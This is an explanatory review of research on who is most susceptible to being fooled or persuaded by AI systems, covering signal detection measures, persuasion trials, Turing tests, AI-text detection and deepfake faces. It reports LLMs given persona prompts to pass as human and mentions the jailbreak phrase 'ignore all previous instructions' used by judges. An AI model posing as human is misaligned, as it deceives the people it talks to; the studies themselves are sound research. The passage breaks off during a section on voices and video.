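# Who Is Most Susceptible to Being Fooled or Persuaded by AI Systems

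## What being fooled and being persuaded mean, and how susceptibility is measured

AI systems can hold conversations that pass for human ones, produce faces and voices that seem real, argue for a political position, and write fraudulent emails that get people to pay. Susceptibility is how much more likely one person is than another to be fooled by an AI system, change their mind because of it, or act on what it produces, given that both encounter it.

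Two technologies matter most here. A large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, is an AI system trained on text to write and converse. Synthetic media, or deepfakes, are images, voices or video made or altered with AI to look or sound real.

The word "susceptible" covers several different tasks, and skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at another, though people tend to assume there is a single gullible type, usually someone old. The claim "older people are more susceptible to AI" can't be tested until it specifies what they are more susceptible to.

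### Four different outcomes

A person can mistake an AI for a human. In the usual test, a participant chats by text with an unseen partner and then judges whether it was a person or a machine. A person can also mistake synthetic media, such as a computer-generated face or voice, for the real thing. Both are mistakes about a fact, so researchers can mark the answers right or wrong.

A change of opinion can't be scored as right or wrong, so researchers ask how much someone agrees with a statement before and after they talk with a chatbot. Participants may change their minds even when they know they are talking to a chatbot. Actions such as clicking a link, handing over a password or sending money are a separate outcome. Someone in a hurry can click on a message they would have called suspicious if asked, and a person can change their opinion without ever acting on it.

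Persuasion is not in itself harmful, which distinguishes it from manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest argument that the person can endorse, but concedes that researchers disagree about where one ends and the other begins. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a subset of persuasion and measures changes in belief and behaviour separately, each against a control group.

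Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) groups most accounts into three families, which define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each has trouble with some cases. For example, if manipulation is hidden influence, subliminal advertising counts but nagging and guilt trips do not, because people usually notice them.

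Persuasion experiments mostly avoid this dispute by recording whether participants' opinions changed. A participant persuaded by good evidence from the chatbot counts the same as one persuaded by something it made up, so a person who is easy to persuade in such an experiment is not necessarily gullible.

### Telling fake from real

For the two outcomes with a right answer, a proper test mixes real items with fake ones and looks at the answers to both. The percentage of fakes a person catches is a bad score by itself, because somebody who calls everything fake catches every one without being able to tell real from fake. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test people on only one kind of item.

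Signal detection theory separates a viewer's ability to spot fakes from their general suspicion. It assumes that every item seems fake to some degree, and that the viewer answers "fake" when this impression is stronger than some cut-off. The impressions from fakes form one bell curve and those from real items form another. The curves overlap, so people make errors. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the viewer's cut-off from the neutral point where the curves cross.

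Both come from two numbers. Let H be the share of fakes that a person calls fake, and F the share of real items that they call fake. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell the two kinds apart. A positive c means a leaning towards "real", and a negative c a leaning towards "fake". (Some authors leave out the minus sign in the second formula, which reverses the meaning, so it pays to check before comparing studies.)

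Suppose Ana and Ben take the same test, half of it fakes.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes called fake (H) | 80% | 60% |
| Real items called fake (F) | 40% | 20% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 | 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.29 | +0.29 |
| Correct answers overall | 70% | 70% |
| Fakes missed | 20% | 40% |

Ana and Ben are equally good at telling fake from real, and they get the same number of answers right. But Ben misses twice as many fakes as Ana because he tends to assume items are real, while Ana, who is more suspicious, rejects twice as many genuine items as he does.

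Whether Ana or Ben does worse depends on how common fakes are. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 items are fake. Ana catches 8 of the fakes and wrongly rejects 396 real items, while Ben catches 6 and wrongly rejects 198. Ben's accuracy is now 80% and Ana's is 60%, though neither judges items any differently than before. Ana may still have the better policy if the items are phone calls and a fake one can empty a bank account, because she misses fewer fakes.

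Percent correct can mislead even on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of item. Wixted gives the example of two people in a memory test, one with H = 84% and F = 16%, the other with H = 98% and F = 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, but their accuracy scores are 84% and 74%, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the first has the better memory.

d′ is free of bias only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal-width assumption as particularly suspect. It also can't be calculated directly when someone catches every fake or never rejects a real item, because z is then infinite, so researchers have to move those rates slightly away from 1 or 0. d′ can also fall below zero. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, two control groups averaged about −0.5 because they tended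 to call real faces synthetic more readily than synthetic ones. People with such scores are detecting a real difference between the two kinds of face, rather than guessing, but are mistaking which kind is synthetic.

### How age can pull in two directions

The best illustration of why the two measures need separating comes from research on news headlines, not AI. In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) pooled the raw data from 31 US experiments, in which 11,561 participants made 256,337 judgements of whether a headline was true or false. On average, participants were right 68% of the time and had no bias towards answering "true" or "false".

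Older participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones. The coefficient was 0.38 on the d′ scale for a difference of two standard deviations in age, which is about 31 years. They were also readier to answer "false", with a shift of −0.19 in response bias (the sign works as it does for c above). The model implies that a 72-year-old correctly rejects about 84% of false headlines, against 73% for a participant of the average age, 41. Both wrongly reject about 29% of true headlines, because the older participant's extra skill and extra suspicion cancel out on true headlines, although they add up on false ones. A study that tested only false headlines would have found a large advantage for age but could not have shown that half of it came from suspicion.

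Education had no credible effect on discrimination, though more educated people leaned slightly towards believing headlines. People who did well on a test of analytical thinking were much better at telling true headlines from false ones (0.66) and were also more suspicious of headlines in general. Having seen a headline before made people much more likely to call it true (1.03), with no credible gain in discrimination. Only six of the experiments had asked about prior exposure.

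Two cautions apply to the age result. The oldest of the three age groups was broad, running from 48 to 88, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Educated but easily fooled?*. More important, people judge headlines using their knowledge of politics and of how newspapers write, which doesn't guarantee that they can recognize a cloned voice.

### Who changes their mind more

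For opinions and actions, the researcher needs a comparison group. The standard design assigns people at random either to talk with a persuasive AI or to do something else, and the persuasive effect is the difference in average outcome between the two groups. Asking who is more persuadable means asking whether that difference is larger for some people than for others. In symbols:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

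Y(1) is the opinion a person would hold after talking with the AI, and Y(0) is the opinion the same person would hold without it. No experiment can observe Y(1) − Y(0) for an individual, because nobody experiences both conditions. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average difference for a group, τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], where E is the average over people in the group and X = x means that they share a trait, such as being over 65. If τ(x) varies with a trait, that trait is called a moderator.

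It is easy to mistake a group's level for its effect. Here are invented figures for agreement with some policy, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Without the AI | After talking with the AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| Under 30 | 40 | 52 | 12 |

The older group agrees more in both conditions. A researcher who surveyed only people who had talked with the AI would find the over-65s 12 points more in favour and might well conclude that the AI caused the difference, even though their views moved only a third as far as those of the young. Researchers could make the same mistake when they find that people who trust AI agree more with what a chatbot argues, because those people may have agreed before the conversation.

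Experimenters also randomly assign only the AI treatment, not traits such as age. If τ(x) is larger for older people, the cause could be age, schooling, or how much time they have for the conversation. Knowing which may not matter much for deciding whom to protect, but it matters a great deal for explaining the difference or predicting whether it will still exist in twenty years.

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object that most of these trials reduce persuasion to a short-term shift between two surveys. When they read the transcripts of an experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories, they found participants dismissing it as naive because it accepted whatever it was told as true. Experimenters rarely ask beforehand what participants think they are talking to, so a small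 average effect in some group could mean that nobody was persuaded much, or that some people were persuaded while others became more committed to their original views.

### Why differences between groups are hard to detect

Even with the right design, most experiments are too small to find moderators. The statistician Andrew Gelman quantified the problem in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) and expanded on it in a 2023 post of the same title. An interaction is a difference in the size of an effect between two groups.

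Take N people, half of them old and half young, with half of each age group assigned to the AI. Write σ for the spread of answers within each cell. The estimate of the overall effect compares two averages of N/2 people each, so its standard error (its typical distance from the truth) is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The estimate of the age difference compares two effects, and so involves four averages of N/4 people each:

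√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The noise has doubled. Suppose the difference between groups is also half the size of the overall effect. For instance, if the effect is 15 points for the old and 25 for the young, the average is 20 and the difference is 10. Half the signal with twice the noise gives a quarter of the signal-to-noise ratio. Since noise shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, making up that factor of 4 takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

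If a chatbot moves opinions by 5 points on a 100-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25, a study needs about 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. To have the same chance of detecting that the chatbot moves young people 2.5 points more than old people, the study needs about 12,500.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumption that the difference is half the main effect. Readers of Gelman's first post objected that nothing guarantees this, and he agrees that it is only a starting point. The factor falls to 4 if the AI moves one group by 10 points and the other by 30, and the original sample is large enough if it moves one group by 40 points and the other not at all. But moderate differences seem more likely than such large ones, and detecting them takes a larger sample.

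On Gelman's assumptions, a study with an 80% chance of detecting its main effect has a 10% chance of detecting the difference between groups. Estimates that reach statistical significance overstate the true difference more than threefold on average, because only an exaggerated estimate would be large enough to be significant. Chances this low are close to normal in psychology. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reviewed 159 studies from influential journals and found a median chance of 18% of detecting an interaction of typical size. So when a persuasion trial with a thousand participants reports no significant difference by age, that is weak evidence that people of different ages respond alike, and a dramatic subgroup result from a trial of that size has probably been inflated by chance.

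### From susceptibility to harm

Outside the laboratory, how much harm a group suffers depends on more than how easily its members fall for things:

expected harm = chance of exposure × chance of being fooled once exposed × loss if fooled

A person's expected loss from a scam depends on the chance that it reaches them, the chance that they fall for it if it does, and the amount they then lose. Susceptibility is the second of these. Suppose that in a given year a scam reaches 40% of retired people, and 5% of those it reaches fall for it, losing $5,000 each. It reaches only 10% of students, but 10% of those fall for it, losing $500 each. Per thousand people in each group, that makes 20 retired victims and 10 student victims, and the expected loss is $100 per retired person and $5 per student. The students are twice as susceptible, but victim statistics alone would suggest the opposite because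 the scam reaches fewer of them. Their expected loss is also lower because they have less money to lose.

Fraud statistics also count only the victims who come forward, and groups may differ in how often they do. Fraud losses by age can therefore show where the damage falls, but not who is more susceptible. They are still the right data for other decisions, such as where a bank should put its fraud staff.

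Different measures of susceptibility to misinformation seem to give different results for older people. Sultan and colleagues cite earlier research in which older Americans visited more low-quality news sites and shared more false news than younger Americans did. In their own data, however, older people were better at telling true headlines from false ones. Older people's greater exposure to low-quality news would explain part of this difference. People who can spot a false story when asked may also not consider whether a story is true before sharing it.

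### Who takes part in the studies

Much of the evidence comes from people who sign up on websites to do small tasks for money. Akbulut and colleagues also recruited this way. These samples are cheap and large, which makes them very attractive given the arithmetic above. But the people the public worries about most are the least likely to be included, and people who don't use the internet can't enrol at all. Sultan and colleagues included only studies of healthy adults, which excludes people with dementia, and they warn that older people who join online studies probably have better digital skills than others their age. Very old participants are also scarce. In their pooled data, an age two standard deviations above the average is only about 72.

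Scores can depend on where participants are recruited. Participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk scored 0.60 higher on the d′ scale than those from Lucid, another source of paid participants. That gap is larger than the one the researchers found for a 31-year difference in age. It could reflect attention, practice with this kind of task, or how each company screens its members.

Volunteers also know that they are in a study. People asked to sort real items from fakes, in a set where about half are fake, are more on guard than they would be while scrolling through their phones. This can distort response bias more than any other measure, and response bias varied widely between headline experiments, with some samples leaning towards "true" and others towards "false". Comparisons between groups within one study are affected less than absolute rates, provided that being on guard helps both groups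 equally, which is doubtful when one group includes 80-year-olds who have never taken an online test.

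## Mistaking a chatbot for a person

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a text conversation. He meant it as a way to approach the question of whether machines can think. Researchers now use the Turing test to measure how often people mistake an AI for a person, and to find out which people do. They run it in two forms.

In the two-party form of the test, a judge chats with one unseen partner, who is either a person or an AI. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then at UC San Diego, put such a test on a public website in 2023. The site randomly matched each visitor with another visitor or an AI. The judge wrote first, and the two sides took turns sending messages of up to 300 characters. The AI's replies were delayed to imitate the time a person takes to read and type. After at most five minutes, the judge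 decided whether the partner was human and then learned the answer.

The three-party test is closer to Turing's original. The judge chats with a person and an AI side by side, knows that there is one of each, and has to pick the human. Suspicious judges can't call everyone a machine, as they can in the two-party test, so response bias matters much less. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so if judges pick the AI more often than that, it seems more human to them than the real people do.

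### Students against paid participants

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight five-minute rounds, four as the judge and four as the person being judged. The AI opponents were three LLMs and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

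Two of the LLMs played some rounds with a persona prompt, an instruction to act as a particular character. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the full prompt, which describes a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses some slang, never ends a sentence with a full stop and mostly replies in under five words. In the other rounds, the LLMs had only background information and a brief instruction to convince the judge that they were human.

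| How often judges picked the AI as the human | Students | Paid participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Across both groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73% of the time. That is much worse than guessing, so they must have noticed some difference between the two partners and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The result also held up in a later round of longer, 15-minute chats with 205 paid participants, where judges picked GPT-5 with the same persona 59% of the time.

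Students did better than paid participants against all six opponents, by 6 to 21 points. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on what they shared with the other human, such as the latest slang or where people eat lunch on campus. This is plausible but untested. Students also did better with almost every other line of questioning, including logic and maths problems, where knowing the campus doesn't help. The result of a three-party test also depends on the human partner, so perhaps the students were no better as judges and their fellow students were just easier to recognise as people. Most students still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a classmate.

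### Whether knowing about AI helps

Different versions of the paper on the 2023 public test support opposite claims about who is susceptible. In the first version, *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen analysed 1,405 games and found that age, education, familiarity with LLMs, chatbot use and the number of games played did not predict accuracy. They warned that even people who understand these systems deeply may be susceptible.

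The later version of *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, which has more data (4,730 games), found that people were more accurate if they reported knowing more about LLMs (z = 2.59) or had played more games (z = 7.43). Education and chatbot use still made no difference. A z above about 2 counts as statistically significant, but it measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the advantage.

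The knowledge effect is fragile. It came mostly from the gap between people with no knowledge of LLMs and people with some. It also disappeared when Jones and Bergen scored judges by d′, which accounts for bias toward one answer, instead of accuracy (all p > 0.1). Because 83% of the games they analysed had an AI partner, a judge who called everyone a machine would have been right 83% of the time, so the people who knew about LLMs may just have been more suspicious. But 88% of participants played fewer than four games, which makes any individual's d′ extremely noisy, so a real but small effect could easily have been missed.

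The practice effect looks more solid, though the z of 7.43 probably overstates it. The most convincing AI, a GPT-4 persona code-named Dragon, was the opponent in 709 first games but only 146 later ones. Experienced players therefore mostly faced easier opponents, and the analysis that Jones and Bergen describe does not adjust for this. With the type of opponent held constant, their counts imply that Dragon fooled 51% of first-time players and roughly 44% of returning ones, while judges recognised real people in 63% of first games and about 68% of later ones. So practice, with the answer revealed after each game, may improve accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points. Even that could be an overestimate if people who were already good at the game were more likely to return.

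Neither effect reappeared consistently in the three-party study. Age, knowledge of LLMs and chatbot use had no consistent link with accuracy in the five-minute games, and no trait predicted accuracy in the 15-minute ones. With only two to four rounds per participant, the samples are too small to rule out modest differences. The students were also nearly all about 21, so their results can't be used to assess the effect of age. Still, the data make it unlikely that any common trait, such as being young or using chatbots every day, gives strong protection.

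### Questions and cues

How judges conduct the conversation seems to matter more than who they are. In the five-minute games, 61% of conversations included small talk and 50% touched on opinions, feelings or experiences. Judges who asked about the weather or about human experiences were among the least accurate. LLMs learn from enormous amounts of text in which people describe being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, so they have many such descriptions to imitate.

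The most accurate judges typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make the model drop its role. Few people tried either. Jones and Bergen point out that these tactics may not be why those judges were accurate, because people who think of them may be better judges anyway. The most reliable reasons judges gave for their choices were that a partner dodged questions or lacked knowledge that any AI would have.

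Style was the most common reason, but an unreliable one. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected Finns to catch it because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In earlier research, even second-generation Finnish Somalis raised in the country had found majority Finns hard to imitate. Yet of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

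Half of the judges began by looking at language. In 23 exchanges they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and routines. They may have done better still when they probed for known LLM weaknesses, though that result fell just short of statistical significance.

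In earlier imitation games between people, language was the most reliable way to expose an outsider. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the judges knew their own culture well enough but had an outdated idea of what AI can do. Their sample is small enough that the results are also consistent with a true accuracy of 60%. They also told the model to match the length of the human's answers, which removed one possible clue.

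### Reading a conversation instead of having it

Most people who come across a chatbot posing as a person on social media will read its exchanges with others without talking to it themselves. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave students transcripts from the 2023 public test. The students correctly judged whether they were reading a person or a chatbot 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original judges. But the original judges came from social media, so differences between the two groups could explain the gap.

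*Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) repeated the comparison with live judges and readers from the same student population. This time the readers scored 60% and the live judges 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking their own questions helped the judges little, perhaps because most people ask questions that LLMs handle easily. The readers judged GPT-4o, playing a casual character who makes spelling mistakes, to be human 84% of the time, but judged actual humans to be human only 73% of the time. The readers' knowledge and experience of LLMs again made no detectable difference.

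### Recognising AI-written text

Experience with LLMs seems to make a large difference in recognizing AI-written articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge 60 English non-fiction articles, half of them by GPT-4o. Four who never used LLMs, or didn't use them for writing, caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones (d′ of roughly 0.1). Five who often used LLMs for writing and editing caught 93% and wrongly flagged only 3 or 4% (d′ above 3). These five went on to judge 300 articles in all, half written by people and half by one of three LLMs. Their majority vote was wrong once, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or written under instructions to sound human.

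The inexperienced readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI writing. The experienced readers knew which words LLMs overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and recognised formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers were nearly as confident, averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 for the experienced readers.

Nine people is a tiny sample, even for a difference this large. Russell and colleagues found one freelancer who excelled and recruited four more with similar backgrounds, so the skill may come from working with text for a living as much as from using ChatGPT. It can also fail on newer models. One of the five caught at least 87% of the articles in each batch from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those from the newer o1-pro, and none when o1-pro had instructions to sound human. This reader had relied too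 much on informality as a sign of a human author.

A much larger experiment with short texts found a much weaker benefit from frequent chatbot use. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed 3,824 people pairs of answers to questions about a short story, one by a person and one by an LLM. Some had to pick out the AI's answer and others the human's. With GPT-4, d′, a measure of accuracy on which 0 is chance, was 1.36 for finding the AI and 1.10 for finding the human. With GPT-5, it fell to 0.77 and 0.27. Frequent chatbot users did better only when looking for GPT-5's answer.

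A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typos and punctuation still identified the source of 93% of the GPT-5 pairs, down from 98% for GPT-4. People had relied mainly on length, because GPT-4 wrote longer answers than humans, but GPT-5 mostly did not. They made only modest use of the punctuation and typos that still distinguished GPT-5 from humans.

Skill at spotting AI-written articles probably carries over poorly to live chats, though nobody appears to have tested the same people on both. If frequent chatbot use taught people to spot chatbots in conversation, the Turing tests should have shown it, and they mostly haven't. An article gives the reader hundreds of words in a model's default style, whereas a chatbot given a persona prompt drops that style and replies in a few words. Judges in the Turing tests also reported how often they talk to chatbots, which isn't the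 same as editing AI text for a living, and nobody has yet recruited people who do that as judges in a live test.

Models that keep more of their usual habits are easier to identify as AI. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), a test with group chats, the AIs wrote messages more than three times as long as people's, and human judges were 72% accurate. Length can't fully explain this, because judges did about equally well against terse and wordy models. People can still identify machines fairly often in speech, too. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners classified spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time.

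### Native speakers and local knowledge

There is hardly any evidence on whether people judging text in their second language are more likely to miss cues of style. All nine of Russell and colleagues' readers were native English speakers. The well-known finding about non-native speakers concerns their writing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reviews evidence that detection software wrongly flags their English as AI-generated more often than that of native speakers. But this depends on the language. Non-native writers' English tends to be more predictable than native writers', which misleads some detectors, whereas *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports that essays by non-native writers of Czech are less predictable on average than those by native writers.

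One small study has tested whether local knowledge helps outside the chat setting. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, asked 56 South Africans and 33 people of other nationalities to rate true South African news stories and false versions that GPT-4o had written. The South Africans believed both kinds of story more than the other group did, a pattern typical of response bias. This made them more accurate on real stories and less accurate on fakes, so the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The task was to spot false news, which people can do well without knowing who wrote it.

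### Age and seeing a machine as human-like

Older people seem more likely to see human qualities in machines. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,485 US adults aged 18 to 77. Each put 20 ready-made questions about health, travel, cooking and work to a simulated LLM and then rated it. Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that isn't human, was lowest in Generation Z (then aged 18 to 26), who scored 1.1 points below the average of the four generations on a 25-point scale. Baby boomers (58 to 77) and millennials (27 to 42) both scored about 0.5 points above that average.

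Generation Z also trusted the system less and thought its answers less accurate. But scores did not rise steadily with age. Baby boomers also rated accuracy lower than the two generations in between did, and the youngest and oldest generations differed in anthropomorphism by only 1.6 points out of 25. The age bands imply that the survey dates from about 2023, when many older participants would have had little experience of chatbots. A single survey also can't show whether today's young people will become more trusting as they age or stay sceptical.

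Nobody in this experiment had to judge whether they were dealing with a machine. People can find a chatbot warm and natural while knowing what it is, and they can mistake a friendly chatbot for a human because they expect chatbots to be cold and mechanical. Some judges in the three-party test picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Whether trust in AI makes people easier to persuade is a separate question.

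Older adults have not done clearly worse with text in studies that measured detection directly. Age did not predict accuracy in the 15-minute Turing tests, though participants averaged 41 and few can have been over 70. Cohn and colleagues cite a study of German speakers aged 18 to 64 that found no relationship between age and how well people recognised AI-written text. They also cite a study in which 13-to-23-year-olds as a group couldn't tell AI-written text from human writing, although the older participants and those at college did better.

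## Mistaking synthetic faces, voices and video for real ones

On average, people are barely better than chance at telling synthetic media from real media. *As good as chance* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Medium | Average accuracy | Range of uncertainty | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38–83% | 8 |
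| Video | 57% | 48–67% | 26 |
| Images | 53% | 42–65% | 18 |
| Text | 52% | 37–66% | 15 |

Diel and colleagues describe all of this as chance level because every range includes 50%. For audio, the range comes from only eight results and is too wide to show whether the average is poor or respectable. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) has more data on still images of faces, from 36 studies with 13,197 people. The average was 56.1%, which is reliably above chance but too low to be of much practical use.

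In both reviews, people tend to answer "real". Stockner and colleagues found higher accuracy for real faces than for synthetic ones, and Diel and colleagues estimate that people correctly identify about 39% of fakes.

The averages also combine fakes that vary widely in difficulty. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a video experiment in which participants were 71% accurate on fakes classed as easy and 25% on those classed as very difficult. Results can therefore depend heavily on which fakes a researcher chooses, so comparisons between people within one study are more trustworthy than comparisons across studies.

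Stockner and colleagues found that accuracy varied with publication year, study quality, the type of fake and how participants answered. Those are features of experiments, so they don't show who is more susceptible. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviews 40 studies and lists personal traits that matter, including cognitive ability and analytical thinking. But the studies measured performance in so many ways that they were hard to compare, and most of what follows rests on individual experiments.

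### Faces that seem more real than photographs

Some synthetic faces seem more real to people than photographs of actual people, an effect called hyperrealism. Much of the evidence involves faces made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces faces and another is trained to distinguish them from photographs. Training the two against each other makes the faces steadily more realistic.

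The usual explanation for why GAN faces seem real is that GANs favour the features most common in their training photographs, so the faces come out unusually average. Average faces are easy to process and feel familiar, and people may take that familiarity as a sign that a face is real. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) cites newer work that casts some doubt on this explanation, in which the averageness of a synthetic face did not reliably predict how real it seemed.

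Hyperrealism also depends on the generator. Ivory and colleagues used faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which makes an image by gradually removing noise from a random pattern. Their participants judged 74% of the photographs to be real, but only 43% of the synthetic faces.

ChatGPT, like older GANs, can produce hyperrealistic faces. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, gave the chatbot 96 photographs of strangers and had it invent a new person to match each one. They then adjusted the colour, contrast and blur of the new images to resemble the photographs. They estimated that viewers judged 62% of the photographs and 80% of the synthetic faces to be real. Discrimination (d′) averaged −0.5, well below the zero expected from guessing.

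The ethnicity of the faces may also matter. A reanalysis of an earlier GAN experiment found hyperrealism for White faces but not for others. Ivory and colleagues suggest that the effect might arise only when synthetic faces resemble those a viewer is used to seeing. More than half of the participants in their own study were Black, and the study used faces of several ethnicities. Alternatively, the GAN may have been trained on more White faces and so become better at producing them.

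### Older viewers and synthetic faces

Hyperrealism seems to be stronger in older people. *When fakes feel real* (Washburn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared how 61 adults aged 18 to 37 and 86 aged 60 to 89 rated faces while lying in a brain scanner. Each person saw 40 photographs and 40 faces generated by StyleGAN2, an older GAN, all against a grey background. Each face appeared for three seconds, and participants then had three more seconds to rate it on an 11-point scale from 100% likely to be fake to 100% likely to be real.

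| Average rating (likelihood of being real) | Aged 18–37 | Aged 60–89 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 52% | 52% |
| Synthetic faces | 54% | 63% |

Both age groups rated the synthetic faces as more real than the photographs, but the gap was more than four times as large among the older participants. General trustfulness can't explain this, because participants who trusted all faces more would also have rated the photographs higher, and the two groups rated the photographs the same. The older participants must have taken something in the synthetic faces as a sign of a real person.

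Poor health or a lack of schooling is also an unlikely explanation. Washburn and colleagues excluded people with serious neurological conditions or uncorrected poor eyesight, and the older group had about two more years of education than the younger one. Slow reactions can't account for the high ratings either, because the computer recorded late answers as 50%, which would have pulled a slow group's average towards the middle of the scale.

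The size of the effect is less certain than the statistics suggest. The statistical model accounted for differences in how real people found faces in general, but not in how much more real they found the synthetic ones. Models like this tend to make differences between groups look more certain than they are, so the result needs repeating with new participants.

Washburn and colleagues offer possible explanations. Older adults rely more on familiarity when making judgments, and sometimes accept faces as familiar that they have never seen. If synthetic faces feel familiar because they are average, older adults would find them especially convincing. Older adults are also more likely to overlook small alterations in photographs, so they may miss the subtle flaws that reveal a fake. Both ideas come from earlier research, and this experiment didn't test either.

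A third idea involves the anterior insula, a part of the brain that helps people notice things that stand out or seem untrustworthy. In the scans, it was less active when participants looked at synthetic faces than at photographs, and the more real a face seemed, the less active it was. Washburn and colleagues interpret this as a muted warning signal. But the insula could instead have been less active because participants had already accepted the faces as real.

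The insula results did not differ by age among the 59 younger and 67 older participants with usable scans. A weak insula response might therefore help explain why people fall for these faces, but not why older people fall for them more. Washburn and colleagues suggest that the older insula may have become less sensitive, because older participants had a much larger gap in ratings but no larger gap in insula activity. However, they had predicted the opposite pattern and came up with this explanation after seeing the results. They also point to visual areas of the brain that responded more strongly to synthetic faces than to photographs, particularly in younger adults. Those areas might be responding to flaws that the viewer isn't aware of.

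An earlier, larger survey compared age groups on faces from the same generator and found a much smaller difference between them. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China in 2022. Each judged faces, voices or news articles. For faces, the clearest age trend was in Germany, where estimated accuracy fell from 47% in the youngest group to 44% in the oldest. About a quarter of the German and American participants were 65 or over, so a shortage of older people doesn't explain the small effect.

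The two findings may be compatible. Frank and colleagues analysed age using only whether answers were right or wrong, whereas Washburn and colleagues compared degrees of confidence. If an older person goes from 60% to 80% sure that a fake is real, right-or-wrong scoring counts one error in both cases. Frank and colleagues also used equal numbers of faces from four ethnic groups, which would weaken hyperrealism if it mostly occurs with White faces.

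*Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images* also found that older participants were more likely to mistake AI-enhanced pictures of dental patients' smiles for real ones. They also gave higher attractiveness ratings, so perhaps some of them judged a picture to be real because they liked the smile.

### Age, voices and video

The evidence that older people do worse is stronger for sound. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024) had 1,276 North Americans scroll through images, audio clips and videos in an imitation social media feed at their usual browsing speed. All the fakes were made with publicly available tools. Participants correctly identified 65% of the real items and 39% of those with synthetic content, for an overall accuracy of 51%. Those rates imply a d′ of only about 0.1 and a clear bias towards answering "real".

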